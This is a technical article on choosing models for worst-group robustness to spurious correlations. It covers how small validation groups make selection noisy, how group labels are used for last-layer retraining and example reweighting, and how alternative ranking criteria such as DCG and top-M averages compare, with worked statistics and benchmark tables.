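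A good candidate can easily lose to one that guesses at random. If it is 80% accurate on the minority groups, it has a 59% chance of getting at least one of the four minority images wrong, while about three of the 50 candidates that guess at random will get all four right. The candidates in the study all started from the same trained model, so their errors were probably far from independent and a good candidate's real odds somewhat better.

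The harm was clearest for methods with many settings. P-ClArC finds a direction in a network's internal representation corresponding to the spurious attribute, then removes it at a chosen layer. Its search covered 13 positions in the network, two classes, two ways of finding the direction and three ways of summarising the representation, giving up to 156 combinations before counting epochs. On asymmetric CelebA Blond, validation accuracy was highest when the direction was removed at layer 1, but test accuracy was highest at layer 6. On Squares, where the features are simple, layer 1 was best for both.

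On Follicles, the P-ClArC model with the best validation score had a mean group accuracy of 76.6% on the test set. Another candidate, which differed only in how it computed the direction, scored 81.1%. The selected model was therefore at least 4.5 points below the best candidate, even though this dataset had more minority images than the others.

RR-ClArC fine-tunes the network with a penalty for sensitivity to the same kind of direction and has even more settings. Delzer and Bender compared the validation and test scores of its 20 highest-ranked models. On symmetric Squares, the two scores broadly followed the same trend, although three models tied for first place. On Follicles, models with similar validation scores had quite different test scores, and some did worse than the uncorrected classifier. The top-ranked model was still the best of the 20.

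Selection worked less well when the group labels were unreliable. Delzer and Bender repeated the experiments with labels inferred from maps of the pixels that each prediction relied on. On symmetric CelebA Smiling, these labels were only 20% accurate for one of the inferred minority groups and 58% for the other. RR-ClArC's chosen model scored 57.0% on the test set, down from 68.7% with true labels. Another model in the top 20 did about as well as the best one found with true labels, so training had produced a good model that was not selected. On Follicles, the inferred labels left no useful relationship between validation and test scores.

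Methods with fewer settings to tune had less trouble. For Group DRO, Delzer and Bender tuned only the strength of regularisation, trying five values. Deep feature reweighting, which retrains the last layer on a group-balanced sample, had no extra settings to tune. Delzer and Bender think the shorter searches gave these methods fewer chances to fit the minority images by luck, which helped make Group DRO more consistent. The methods also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of search size.

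The study selected models by mean group accuracy instead of the minimum, so it could favor a model with lower worst-group accuracy. On symmetric CelebA Smiling, for example, Group DRO raised mean group accuracy from 51.3% to 56.3% but lowered worst-group accuracy from 7.3% to 4.8%. The study is therefore good evidence that two images per group are too few for ranking similar candidates, but only indirect evidence about selecting by the minimum.

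Two images were still enough to reveal a severe failure. Before any correction, the classifiers had 0% worst-group validation accuracy on five of the eight small dataset versions, and their worst-group test accuracy on those five was between 1% and 12%. On the two versions of CelebA Blond, worst-group validation accuracy was 50%, and test accuracy was 38% and 41%. A tiny validation group can help rule out a model that almost always fails on that group, but it can't show which of several reasonable models is best.

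### Simulations in which the two criteria conflict

Zhang and colleagues found in simulations that worst-group tuning helped with 26,000 training points but became unreliable with 260. They designed the simulations so that improving overall performance could hurt the worst group. The task was to predict a number from a position on a line, and the groups were overlapping intervals. The smallest group had values that differed most from the rest. Correcting the predictions for a neighbouring group lowered the total loss but made predictions worse where that group overlapped the smallest one. Tuning by total loss therefore favoured settings that made this correction, while tuning by worst-group loss favoured more cautious settings that did not.

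With 260 training points, worst-group tuning backfired most clearly for Sleeping Expert, an algorithm that chooses at random among predictors. Its worst-group loss was higher than when it was tuned for total loss. Even with 26,000 points, worst-group tuning reduced its worst-group loss only slightly and raised its total loss substantially.

This backfiring is worse than a wasted search, because the worst group would have been better off if the researchers had ignored that group during tuning. But the clearest case is an algorithm whose own randomness adds to the validation noise. The smaller runs also had a hundredth of the training data, so the candidates were probably less stable. The figures of 26,000 and 260 are not thresholds for validation set size.

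### How many examples are enough?

Selection for JTT still worked with nine blond men in the validation set, while Delzer and Bender found selection unreliable with two images per minority group and sometimes with about a dozen. These results are compatible because the number of images needed depends on how much the candidate models differ in accuracy. Suppose the final choice on CelebA is between two models with true accuracies of 81.1% and 40.6% on blond men, like the two versions of JTT. If their errors are independent, comparing them on nine photographs picks the better one about 97% of the time, counting a tie as half a success. On Waterbirds, the corresponding accuracies are 86.7% and 62.5%, and seven images are enough to pick the better model about 85% of the time. This narrower gap may be another reason why performance dropped only on Waterbirds at the smallest validation size.

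The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of the group size needed. Let two candidates have true accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ on the group that decides their scores. To choose the better one with a given probability, the group needs about

$$n\approx z^2\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

examples, where *z* is 1.64 for a probability of 95%. If one good candidate has to beat 49 equally good rivals instead of a single one, *z* rises to about 3.1. The table assumes independent errors and accuracies centred on 80%.

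| True gap in accuracy | Examples needed, one rival | Examples needed, 49 rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 20 | 70 |
| 10 points | 85 | 300 |
| 5 points | 350 | 1,200 |
| 2 points | 2,200 | 7,600 |

The number of validation examples needed depends far more on the accuracy gap between models than on the number of rivals. Halving the gap requires about four times as many examples, while going from one rival to 49 requires about three and a half times as many. Comparing real candidates takes fewer examples than this because they tend to make the same mistakes. If two models with a five-point gap disagree on only 10% of the group, about 105 examples are enough instead of 350.

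A small validation set can provide most of the benefit because selecting by average accuracy often picks a model that is 20 or more points worse on the worst group, and a few dozen minority examples are usually enough to avoid that. Choosing among the good models is much harder. For the three methods in Idrissi and colleagues' study that trained with group labels, the five top-ranked configurations never differed by more than 2.7 points of worst-group test accuracy. The 133 waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds validation set are too few to reliably distinguish models that close together, but choosing the wrong one lowers worst-group accuracy only slightly.

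When a group is very small, two models' accuracies on it must differ by a wide margin to justify preferring one model to the other. The stopping rule in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* adjusts its margin to group size. At 80% accuracy, the margin is 6.8 points for a group of 133 examples and about 30 points for a group of seven. Seven examples are therefore enough to reject a very bad model, but not to choose between two models with similar accuracy.

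The total size of the validation set matters mainly because it affects how many minority examples the set contains. Only about 0.9% of the CelebA validation photographs show blond men, so a researcher who labels photographs at random needs to label about 11,000 to find 100 of them. But the photographs already have hair-colour labels. LaBonte and colleagues count 2,874 blond women and 182 blond men in the validation set, so a researcher who looks only at blond people would need to check the gender in about 1,700 photographs to find 100 men. Collecting extra examples of a rare group this way doesn't bias worst-group accuracy.

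## What happens when the validation groups are also used for training?

Worst-group selection uses group labels only to rank models that already exist. Several methods also fit part of the model to the labelled validation groups. This can produce a better model than any of the existing ones, but it also makes overfitting easier.

When the list of candidates is fixed, the union bound gives a limit on the error that depends on the logarithm of the list's length. Fitting a model to the validation groups searches a continuous space instead of a fixed list. ResNet-50, a common image network in Waterbirds experiments, turns each image into 2,048 numbers, called features, and its last layer combines them linearly into a prediction. With two classes, this layer needs one weight per feature plus a constant, which makes 2,049 parameters. A linear classifier with that many parameters can usually fit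 any labelling of up to 2,049 images, and the whole Waterbirds validation set has only 1,199. Even if the labels were decided by coin tosses, the last layer could score 100% on every validation group, compared with 69% for the majority vote of 50 random classifiers in the earlier coin-toss example. It could still score only 50% on new images.

### The warning from Group DRO

Sagawa and colleagues found the same problem with the training groups in 2019. With standard regularisation, both ERM and Group DRO reached at least 99% accuracy on the worst training group. At that point, a network that recognises birds and one that uses the background and memorises the exceptions both have almost zero loss on their worst group, so comparing their worst-group losses doesn't show which is better.

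Group DRO became useful only when a strong ℓ₂ penalty or early stopping kept the networks from fitting every training example. The ℓ₂ penalty adds a multiple of the sum of squared parameters to the loss. The multiplier is usually 0.0001, but here it was 1 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. The table shows worst-group test accuracy.

| Training | Waterbirds, ERM / Group DRO | CelebA, ERM / Group DRO | MultiNLI, ERM / Group DRO |
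|---|---|---|---|
| Standard regularisation | 60.0% / 76.9% | 41.1% / 41.1% | 65.7% / 66.4% |
| Strong penalty | 21.3% / 84.6% | 37.8% / 86.7% | no improvement |
| Early stopping | 6.7% / 86.0% | 25.0% / 88.3% | 66.0% / 77.7% |

A network that can't fit every example has to trade accuracy on some groups for accuracy on others. ERM favors the large groups, while Group DRO protects accuracy on the small ones. Even so, under Group DRO with the strong penalty, accuracy on the smallest Waterbirds group was 15.4 points lower in testing than in training, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group.

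Those scores are now mostly of historical interest, but the failure would recur if someone trained a whole network on the validation groups. After enough epochs, every candidate would score about 100% on its worst validation group, so the selection rule could not tell which candidate was better.

### Retraining only the last layer

One safeguard is to fit very few parameters. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) introduced a method of this kind, deep feature reweighting. The version that uses the validation set works like this:

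1. Train the network on the training set with ERM, without group labels.
2. Freeze everything except the last layer, so that each image becomes a fixed list of features.
3. Take every validation example from the smallest group and equally many from each other group. On Waterbirds, this gives 4 × 133 = 532 images.
4. Fit a new last layer to those examples. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) describes this step as logistic regression on the frozen features.

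Deep feature reweighting relies on ERM having learned features of the bird as well as the background. In the balanced set, the background no longer predicts the type of bird, so using it would do little to reduce the new layer's loss. The method minimises average loss on data in which every group counts equally, and doesn't use a maximum.

Retraining the last layer can't recover information that earlier layers have discarded. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, argue that networks sometimes lose important attributes this way. They fitted a classifier to selected features from all the layers and improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks. Using more features also gives the classifier more ways to overfit a small group, so it matters which features are selected.

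### Separate data for the features and the classifier

Deep feature reweighting retrains the last layer on examples that the network has never seen. Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen (2022), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, tested how much this matters. They trained a network with ERM on 70% of the training set, then retrained its last layer with Group DRO on the other 30%. For comparison, they retrained the last layer on data the network had learned from. They used the validation set only for model selection.

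| Data for retraining the last layer | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same data as the features | 75.2% | 69.2% | 67.9% | 67.6% |
| Separate 30% | 89.6% | 90.6% | 77.9% | 68.6% |

Retraining on separate data raised worst-group test accuracy by 10 to 21 points on three of the datasets, but by only one point on CivilComments. Memorisation explains the benefit of separate data. If a network has memorised an image of a waterbird on land, it classifies that image correctly, so the image's loss is close to zero and it has little effect on retraining. The image's features may also differ from those of new images of waterbirds on land. When Nguyen and colleagues plotted the features, the minority groups stood out more clearly among unseen images than among training images.

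They also tested whether separate data was enough without limiting the number of parameters retrained. Retraining the whole network with Group DRO on the separate 30% gave 79.8% on Waterbirds, compared with 90.2% for retraining only the last layer. The figures were 78.3% and 90.4% on CelebA, 75.1% and 78.0% on MultiNLI, and equal on CivilComments. Retraining the whole network also required a search over regularisation strengths, which was mostly unnecessary for the last layer.

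Retraining only the last layer still requires some minority examples. A 5% sample of the Waterbirds training set contained none. With a 10% sample, which would contain about six waterbirds on land, worst-group accuracy was 83.5% and varied by about three points between runs. With 30%, or about 17 waterbirds on land, it was 89.6% and varied by about one point.

### Learning a weight for each training example

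Validation groups can also influence the model indirectly. Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*, use them to decide how much each training example should count. Their method, GSR, solves a bilevel problem, in which one optimisation contains another:

$$\min_{w}\ \max_{g}\ R_g^{\mathrm{tar}}\big(\theta^*(w)\big)\qquad\text{where}\qquad \theta^*(w)=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{i} w_i\,\ell(x_i,y_i;\theta)$$

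The inner problem, on the right, is ordinary training with a nonnegative weight $w_i$ on each example, where the weights sum to one. The outer problem, on the left, is to find the weights whose trained model has the smallest worst-group loss on a *target set*, which is half of the group-annotated validation set. The other half is used for model selection.

A whole network would make this nearly useless as well as expensive, because a network that fits every example perfectly does so under almost any weights. GSR therefore also separates the features from the classifier:

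1. Set aside part of the training set, such as 10%, and train the network on the rest with ERM.
2. Freeze everything but the last layer, and give all the set-aside examples equal weight.
3. Fit the last layer to the weighted set-aside examples, with an ℓ₂ penalty.
4. Measure the loss on each target group, and give groups with high loss more say in the next update.
5. Estimate how a change in each example's weight would affect those losses, and adjust the weights accordingly.
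6. Score the new last layer on the selection half, keep it if its worst-group loss is no higher than the previous best, and go back to step 3.

The estimate in step 5 comes from the fact that the gradient of the weighted training loss is zero at the inner minimum. If $w_i$ changes slightly, the parameters have to move so that the gradient stays zero. Writing *H* for the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of that loss, this gives

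$$\frac{d\theta^*}{dw_i}=-H^{-1}\nabla\ell(x_i,y_i;\theta^*)$$

and, by the chain rule,

$$\frac{dR_g^{\mathrm{tar}}}{dw_i}=-\nabla R_g^{\mathrm{tar}}(\theta^*)^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla\ell(x_i,y_i;\theta^*)$$

Statisticians call this quantity an influence function. If it is negative, giving example *i* more weight should reduce the loss on group *g*. The penalty in step 3 ensures that *H* has an inverse, and a last layer is small enough for a computer to work with that inverse. Removing the Hessian from GSR lowered its average worst-group accuracy over four benchmarks from 82.5% to 79.4%.

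No validation example enters the inner training loss, but GSR can still overfit the target set. The fitted last layer is a combination of the set-aside examples' features, and the example weights help determine that combination. On CelebA, there are about 16,000 weights, one for each image in 10% of the training set, while half the validation set contains about 91 blond men. Qiao and colleagues found that overfitting happened easily on CelebA when they used the same examples for both reweighting and selection.

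The next table compares several uses of the validation labels by worst-group test accuracy.

| Method | Use of the validation group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | Selection only | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Deep feature reweighting | Retraining the last layer | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Half for retraining, half for selection | 90.9% | 88.5% | 77.4% | 70.3% |
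| GSR | Half for example weights, half for selection | 92.9% | 87.0% | 78.5% | 71.7% |

All three methods that fit something to the validation groups beat JTT on every dataset. This doesn't prove that fitting is always the better use of labels, because the training methods also differ in other ways. CnC, which trains a network to represent examples of the same class similarly, uses validation group labels only for selection and reached 88.8% on CelebA, higher than any method in the table. GSR beats deep feature reweighting only on the two text datasets. It ties on Waterbirds and does worse on CelebA.

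GSR does have an advantage when the training labels are unreliable. When Qiao and colleagues mislabelled up to 40% of the set-aside examples, worst-group accuracy fell only slightly. On Waterbirds, GSR gave nearly all the mislabelled minority examples weights close to zero. Qiao and colleagues kept the target and selection sets clean, so they didn't test how GSR handles errors in the validation labels.

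### Updating group weights from held-out losses

A more restricted approach learns only one weight per group from the validation set. Wang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Distillation for Worst-class Performance*, did this with classes as the groups. In distillation, a *student* model learns from the probabilities that a *teacher* model has predicted, instead of from the original labels. Their algorithm repeats two steps:

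1. Measure the student's loss on each class in the validation set, multiply the weight of class *y* by $e^{\gamma \hat R_y}$, and rescale the weights to sum to one. Here $\hat R_y$ is the held-out loss and γ is a step size.
2. Train the student a little further on the training set, using the new weights.

For example, suppose two classes have equal weights and held-out losses of 0.2 and 1.0. With γ = 0.5, the new weights are about 0.40 and 0.60, so the second class counts more in the next round of training.

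Group DRO uses the same kind of update, but its training losses are all close to zero once the network fits the training set, a problem that held-out losses avoid. The weights in step 2 could still have no effect on a network that fits every training example, so Wang and colleagues build them into the loss as margins. The higher a class's weight, the further its score has to exceed those of the other classes.

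The experiments used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and TinyImageNet (200 classes). Without distillation, training with validation-driven weights raised worst-class test accuracy from 86.5% to 90.1% on CIFAR-10, from 42.2% to 43.4% on CIFAR-100 and from 10.8% to 16.3% on TinyImageNet. On TinyImageNet, average accuracy fell from 58.6% to 50.5%. With distillation, the best combinations of teacher and student reached worst-class accuracies of 90.9%, 45.3% and 17.8% on the three datasets, in the same order.

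Using the teacher's predictions for the validation images sometimes worked better than using their true labels. On CIFAR-10, a student with an ordinary teacher reached 90.9% when the weight updates used the teacher's predictions, and 89.4% when they used the true labels. The teacher's probabilities spread each image over several classes, which may make the class losses less noisy, but they also introduce the teacher's mistakes.

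Wang and colleagues also tried a simpler adjustment that did overfit. It multiplies the teacher's probability for each class by a coefficient, with the coefficients chosen to maximise worst-class validation accuracy. This raised worst-class test accuracy from 86.5% to 88.6% on CIFAR-10, which had about 500 validation images per class, but lowered it from 42.2% to 38.2% on CIFAR-100, which had about 50. Fitting a hundred coefficients with so few images per class was apparently enough to overfit, even though the teacher's parameters never changed.

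The student's worst-class loss provably approaches the best achievable one, up to sampling error, errors in the teacher's probabilities and a term that shrinks as training continues. The proof assumes that the student can represent everything the teacher can, and that the validation set has at least $8Z\ln(2m/\delta)$ examples. Here *m* is the number of classes, δ is the allowed chance of failure, and *Z* is at least one divided by the rarest class's share of the teacher's predictions. With 100 equally common classes and δ = 5%, the minimum is about 6,600 examples. The CIFAR-100 experiment used 5,000 validation examples, so the theorem does not cover it.

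### Dividing 133 minority examples

A researcher who fits anything to the validation groups needs other labelled examples to choose the settings. The Waterbirds validation set has 133 waterbirds on land. The table shows how different ways of splitting them affect the size of a balanced set for retraining and the standard error of a selection score at 80% accuracy.

| Waterbirds on land for fitting | Waterbirds on land for selection | Balanced fitting set, all four groups | Standard error of the selection score |
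|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 133 | none | 3.5 points |
| 33 | 100 | 132 images | 4.0 points |
| 67 | 66 | 268 images | 4.9 points |
| 100 | 33 | 400 images | 7.0 points |
| 133 | 0 | 532 images | no score |

If half the group is used for fitting, selection optimism with ten equally good, independent candidates would rise from about 5 points to nearly 8. With 50 candidates, four groups and a 5% chance that the bound fails, the union bound on the error would rise from 18 to 26 points.

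The extra noise often does little harm. As with SELF, the candidates after last-layer retraining share the same features, so picking the wrong one probably lowers accuracy less than it would among separately trained networks. This would no longer hold if the researcher checked thousands of settings on the selection half, and GSR checks accuracy on that half after every update.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested their method with only 5% of the validation labels. It reached 87.8% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 87.3% on CelebA, compared with 76.0% and 82.2% for JTT. The Waterbirds sample would have contained about seven waterbirds on land for retraining and selection together. The method needed more careful tuning with so few labels, but using them for both retraining and selection still worked better than using them only for selection, as JTT does.

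Cross-validation can make up for some of the data lost to a split. The researcher fits the last layer on one half, scores it on the other, swaps the halves and averages the two scores, so all 133 images contribute to the score for each setting. After choosing a setting, the researcher can refit the layer on all 133, but then only the test set can give an unbiased score for the final model.

### A bound for settings learned from the validation groups

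The union bound doesn't apply directly when a setting can take any value in a range. Shen, Lin and Wang (2026), in *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*, prove a bound for this case. In the simplest version, the lower level trains a linear classifier *W* on the training groups:

$$\min_W\ \max_{q\in\Delta_G}\ \Big[\sum_{g=1}^{G} q_g L_g^{\mathrm{tr}}(W)-\frac{\eta}{2}\Big\|q-\frac{1}{G}\mathbf 1\Big\|^2+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|W\|^2\Big]$$

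There are *G* groups, $L_g^{\mathrm{tr}}$ is the training loss on group *g*, and *q* gives the group weights. A large η keeps the weights nearly equal, a small η lets the worst group dominate, and λ sets the strength of the ℓ₂ penalty. The upper level picks the λ and η that minimise the largest validation group loss. If $W^*$ is any fixed classifier to compare against, then with high probability the true worst-group loss of the chosen classifier $\hat W$ is at most

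$$L^{\mathrm{worst}}(W^*)+O\Big(\sqrt{\tfrac{\log G}{n_{\mathrm{tr}}}}+\sqrt{\tfrac{\log G}{n_{\mathrm{val}}}}\Big)+\min_{\lambda,\eta}\Big[O(\lambda+\eta)+O\Big(\tfrac{1}{\lambda\eta\,n_{\mathrm{tr}}}\Big)\Big]+O\Big(\sqrt{\tfrac{k\log\rho}{n_{\mathrm{val}}}}\Big)$$

Here $n_{\mathrm{tr}}$ and $n_{\mathrm{val}}$ are the sizes of the smallest training and validation groups, and *k* is the number of settings learned from validation. The bracket contains a trade-off, since stronger regularisation biases the classifier but makes it depend less on individual training examples. The last term is the penalty for tuning, where ρ limits how fast the trained classifier can change as the settings change. If ρ is finite, nearby settings give nearly the same classifier, so the continuous range of settings behaves like a finite grid of distinguishable models.

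The proof needs several conditions:

- The loss is bounded and convex in *W*, and can't change too steeply. Cross-entropy can meet these conditions on a bounded domain, but classification error can't, because it isn't convex.
- Both λ and η stay above some positive minimum. This excludes η = 0, which is the plain min-max objective.
- The training and validation examples are independent, and each group has the same distribution in both sets and in the population where the loss is measured.
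- The lower and upper problems are both solved exactly.

The bound is far too loose for small groups. In the formal theorem for a single learned setting, the tuning term is at least $40M/\sqrt{n_{\mathrm{val}}}$, where *M* is the largest possible loss. With 133 examples, that is about 3.5*M*. The smallest validation group would need about 1,600 examples just to bring this term down to *M*, and none of the five main benchmarks has that many in its smallest group.

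The bound applies even less well to the experiments by Shen and colleagues, because they also use the validation groups to learn the encoder, the part of the network that produces the features. The theorem extends to this case, but *k* then includes every encoder parameter. ResNet-50 has more than 20 million, which makes the tuning term thousands of times larger. The bound also assumes that training finds the exact minimum, but the training algorithm, which Shen, He and colleagues developed in *Penalty-Based First-Order Methods for Bilevel Optimization with Minimax and Constrained Lower-Level Problems* (2026), is only guaranteed to approach a point that satisfies the conditions for an optimum.

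Shen, Lin and Wang tested the method on data with shifts within groups as well as between them. In their version of CelebA, for instance, the blond men wear glasses only in the test set. The full method, which also learns how far to perturb each group's features during training, reached 82.8% worst-group accuracy on CelebA, compared with 59.2% for Group DRO and 65.5% for deep feature reweighting.

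Learning the settings continuously does not seem to be the main reason for the gain over the baselines. Choosing η and a shared perturbation size by grid search, with the rest of the method unchanged, gave a worst-group accuracy of 82.1% on CelebA, which is within the variation between runs. Results on the other two datasets were similarly close. The learned version saves computation by needing one run instead of 20, but the larger gain over the baselines may come from training the encoder on the validation groups. The version of deep feature reweighting in the comparison did not train on those groups, because it retrained its last layer on part of the training set. In the paper's coloured-digit dataset, the validation images of one minority group had the same 90-degree rotation as the test images, so the bilevel method could learn the test shift directly.

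## Do criteria that look beyond the single worst group choose better models?

A researcher can also keep the same candidate models and change only the score that ranks them. Worst-group accuracy comes from one group's examples, so it ignores most of the validation set. Averaging accuracy over several of the worst groups uses more of the data.

Suppose two models have the same *M* worst groups, each group has the same number of examples, and their errors are independent. The mean accuracy over those groups has a standard error $\sqrt{M}$ times smaller than that of a single group. For three groups of 133 examples at 80% accuracy, the standard error is 2.0 points instead of 3.5.

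The drawback is that the mean is no longer an estimate of worst-group accuracy. Let $\Delta_i$ be the better model's lead on the *i*th worst group. Averaging makes the choice more reliable only if

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\Delta_i\ >\ \frac{\Delta_1}{\sqrt{M}}$$

For *M* = 3, choosing by the three-group mean is at least as reliable as choosing by worst-group accuracy if the average lead is at least 58% of the lead on the worst group. If one model is six points better on all three groups of 133 examples, it is chosen 89% of the time by worst-group accuracy and 98% of the time by the mean. If it is six points better on the worst group and no better on the other two, it is chosen only 76% of the time by the mean.

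Averaging also reduces the bias against balanced models. For a model that is truly 80% accurate on four groups of 133, the lowest measured group accuracy is 76.4% on average, while the mean of the lowest three is 78.8% on average. But even with unlimited validation data, the earlier lopsided model, with 78% on one group and 95% on the others, would score nine points higher than this balanced model on the three-group mean.

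Another benefit is fewer ties between models. Accuracy on a group of 75 reviews can take only 76 values. Liu, Zhang and colleagues list the lowest validation accuracy on Amazon for ten training methods, and nine scored 5.3%, 6.7% or 8.0%, which is four, five or six correct answers out of 75. The four methods tied at 6.7% had worst-group test accuracies ranging from 12.0% to 18.7%, the highest of all ten.

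### How the criteria work

The 10th-percentile criterion, which *WILDS* uses for Amazon reviewers, is the accuracy of the group that does worse than 90% of groups. *Stylized Meta-Album* proposes Top-*M* worst-group accuracy, the mean accuracy of the *M* worst groups.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues borrow discounted cumulative gain (DCG) from research on search engines, where results further down the page count for less. They sort the groups from the highest loss to the lowest and compute

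$$\mathrm{DCG@}k=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{l_{(i)}}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

Here $l_{(i)}$ is the *i*th largest group loss, so a lower score is better. The first four weights are 1, 0.63, 0.50 and 0.43. The quantile form applies the same weights to the losses at chosen percentiles, such as every whole percentile from 0 (the worst group) to 10.

To compare the criteria, take two hypothetical models with these accuracies on six equally large groups, sorted separately for each model:

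- Model F: 60%, 76%, 78%, 82%, 84%, 86%
- Model H: 62%, 64%, 66%, 92%, 94%, 96%

The table uses error rates as the losses for DCG and interpolates between groups for percentiles.

| Criterion | Model F | Model H | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst group | 60% | 62% | H |
| Mean of all six groups | 77.7% | 79.0% | H |
| 10th percentile | 68% | 63% | F |
| Mean of the three worst groups | 71.3% | 64.0% | F |
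| DCG@3, group form | 0.66 | 0.78 | F |
| DCG@6, group form | 0.851 | 0.849 | H |
| DCG, percentiles 0 to 10 | 1.78 | 1.81 | F |

For example, model F's DCG@3 is 0.40 + 0.63 × 0.24 + 0.50 × 0.22 = 0.66. H is better on the worst group and on the mean of all the groups, but F, which does badly on one group instead of three, is better on most of the criteria in between. Changing the DCG cutoff from three groups to six reverses the choice.

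With only six groups, the 10th percentile lies halfway between the worst group and the second worst, so the quantile form uses only those two. The two forms of DCG differ more on a dataset like Amazon, which has 1,334 validation reviewers. Over the worst 10%, the group form adds up the weighted accuracies of 133 reviewers and gives the worst one about 4% of the total weight. The quantile form uses roughly every 13th reviewer in that range and gives the worst one about 21%, so it stays closer to worst-group accuracy.

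### Ranking 16 models

Liu, Zhang and colleagues tested whether these criteria rank models in the right order. They used JTT to train 16 versions of a small language model, combining four training lengths for the first model with four weights on the examples that model got wrong. They ranked the 16 versions by each criterion on the validation reviewers and compared each ranking with one based on accuracy on the worst test reviewer. The validation and test sets shared no reviewers. The table gives the cosine similarity between the two rankings, which is 1 if they are identical.

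| Criterion on validation reviewers | Amazon | IMDB | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst group | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Average | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| 10th percentile | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Group DCG, worst 10% | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Group DCG, worst 50% | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Quantile DCG, percentiles 0 to 10 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Quantile DCG, percentiles 0 to 50 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

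The similarities look high partly because ranks are all positive numbers. If each ranking is a list of the numbers 1 to 16, as the paper's other figures suggest, two unrelated rankings have an average cosine similarity of

$$\frac{16\times 8.5^2}{1^2+2^2+\dots+16^2}\approx 0.77$$

On Amazon, neither worst-group accuracy nor average accuracy ranked the models better than chance. The 0.85 for quantile DCG corresponds to a rank correlation of only about 0.34, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement. Roughly one in ten random orderings would do as well. On IMDB and Yelp, every criterion did much better than chance, and the differences between them were small.

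Ties may partly explain why worst-group accuracy did poorly. Liu, Zhang and colleagues report that on all three datasets, six of the 16 models (37.5%) had identical worst-group accuracies and seven (43.75%) had identical 10th-percentile accuracies. The 10th percentile depends less on one unusual reviewer, but it is still a single reviewer's accuracy and can take just as few values. DCG rarely produces ties because it combines many reviewers' accuracies with unequal weights.

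The evidence for DCG is still limited. It comes from only 16 models, all trained with the same method, and the results have no error bars. The best cutoff was 10 on Amazon and 50 on Yelp, and Liu, Zhang and colleagues say they can't yet tell how much smoothing is best. The best criterion also depends on how similarity is measured. With a measure that gives more weight to the top of the ranking, the 10th percentile came first on Amazon, scoring 0.88 against 0.86 for quantile DCG.

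A ranking can also be good overall and still have the wrong model at the top. The experiment doesn't include the test accuracy of the model ranked first by each criterion, so it doesn't measure selection regret. The test ranking is noisy too, because it depends on the worst reviewer's 75 reviews on Amazon and even fewer on IMDB.

The same paper tried rank-based weights in training, with similarly mixed results. One method gave extra weight to mistakes on the worst group only, and a second spread the extra weight over many poorly performing groups according to their rank. The second method had higher worst-group test accuracy than the first on IMDB (25.0% vs. 17.5%) and Amazon (18.7% vs. 17.3%, a difference of one review), but lower accuracy on Yelp (21.0% vs. 25.0%).

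### What changes as groups multiply

*Stylized Meta-Album* tested the criteria more directly, by measuring the worst-group test accuracy of the models each one selected. Its images are photographs redrawn in different visual styles, and *K* classes of subject in *K* styles give *K*² groups. Each class appears mostly in one style in the training set, but the validation and test sets balance the styles.

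The experiment compared tuning classifiers by average accuracy, worst-group accuracy or the mean accuracy of the three worst groups. The classifiers were trained on groups balanced by discarding examples. For each dataset and each *K*, the chosen configuration was trained five times on each of ten random selections of classes and styles, for 50 runs. The table gives worst-group test accuracy for each criterion.

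| Dataset | *K* = 4: average | *K* = 4: worst | *K* = 4: three worst | *K* = 8: average | *K* = 8: worst | *K* = 8: three worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 76.4% | 69.4% | 70.7% | 19.8% | 21.5% | 22.7% |
| Birds | 92.9% | 93.5% | 92.1% | 85.3% | 84.2% | 94.2% |
| Dogs | 53.1% | 50.1% | 49.7% | 31.2% | 34.9% | 34.3% |
| Plants | 80.7% | 83.2% | 83.0% | 64.3% | 59.5% | 66.9% |
| Aerial images | 62.0% | 58.3% | 63.2% | 56.9% | 55.5% | 59.1% |
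| Textures | 30.1% | 33.3% | 40.0% | 5.4% | 4.3% | 6.6% |
| Mean | 65.9% | 64.6% | 66.4% | 43.8% | 43.3% | 47.3% |

The paper's main example is the texture dataset, where tuning on the three worst groups beat worst-group tuning at both *K* = 4 and *K* = 8. Tuning on the three worst groups did better on only three of the six datasets at *K* = 4, but on five at *K* = 8, where there are 64 groups. At *K* = 2, where the three worst groups are three of only four, the two criteria gave nearly the same average result.

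At *K* = 8, even choosing models by average accuracy did better than choosing them by worst-group accuracy on four of the six datasets, though its overall lead was only half a point.

Birds account for about 40% of the total gain from using three groups at *K* = 8. The standard error on birds was 3.2 points with worst-group tuning and 0.2 with the three-group mean, so worst-group tuning probably chose very poor settings in a few of the ten selections. The five runs on each selection share the same data and settings, so the 50 runs are not 50 independent tests of a criterion. The gain on plants is large enough to be fairly convincing anyway, but the gain on textures at *K* = 8 could be chance.

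An appendix to the paper estimates how far the minimum falls as groups multiply. If *K*² group accuracies are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected minimum is roughly

$$\mu-\sigma\sqrt{2\ln K^2}$$

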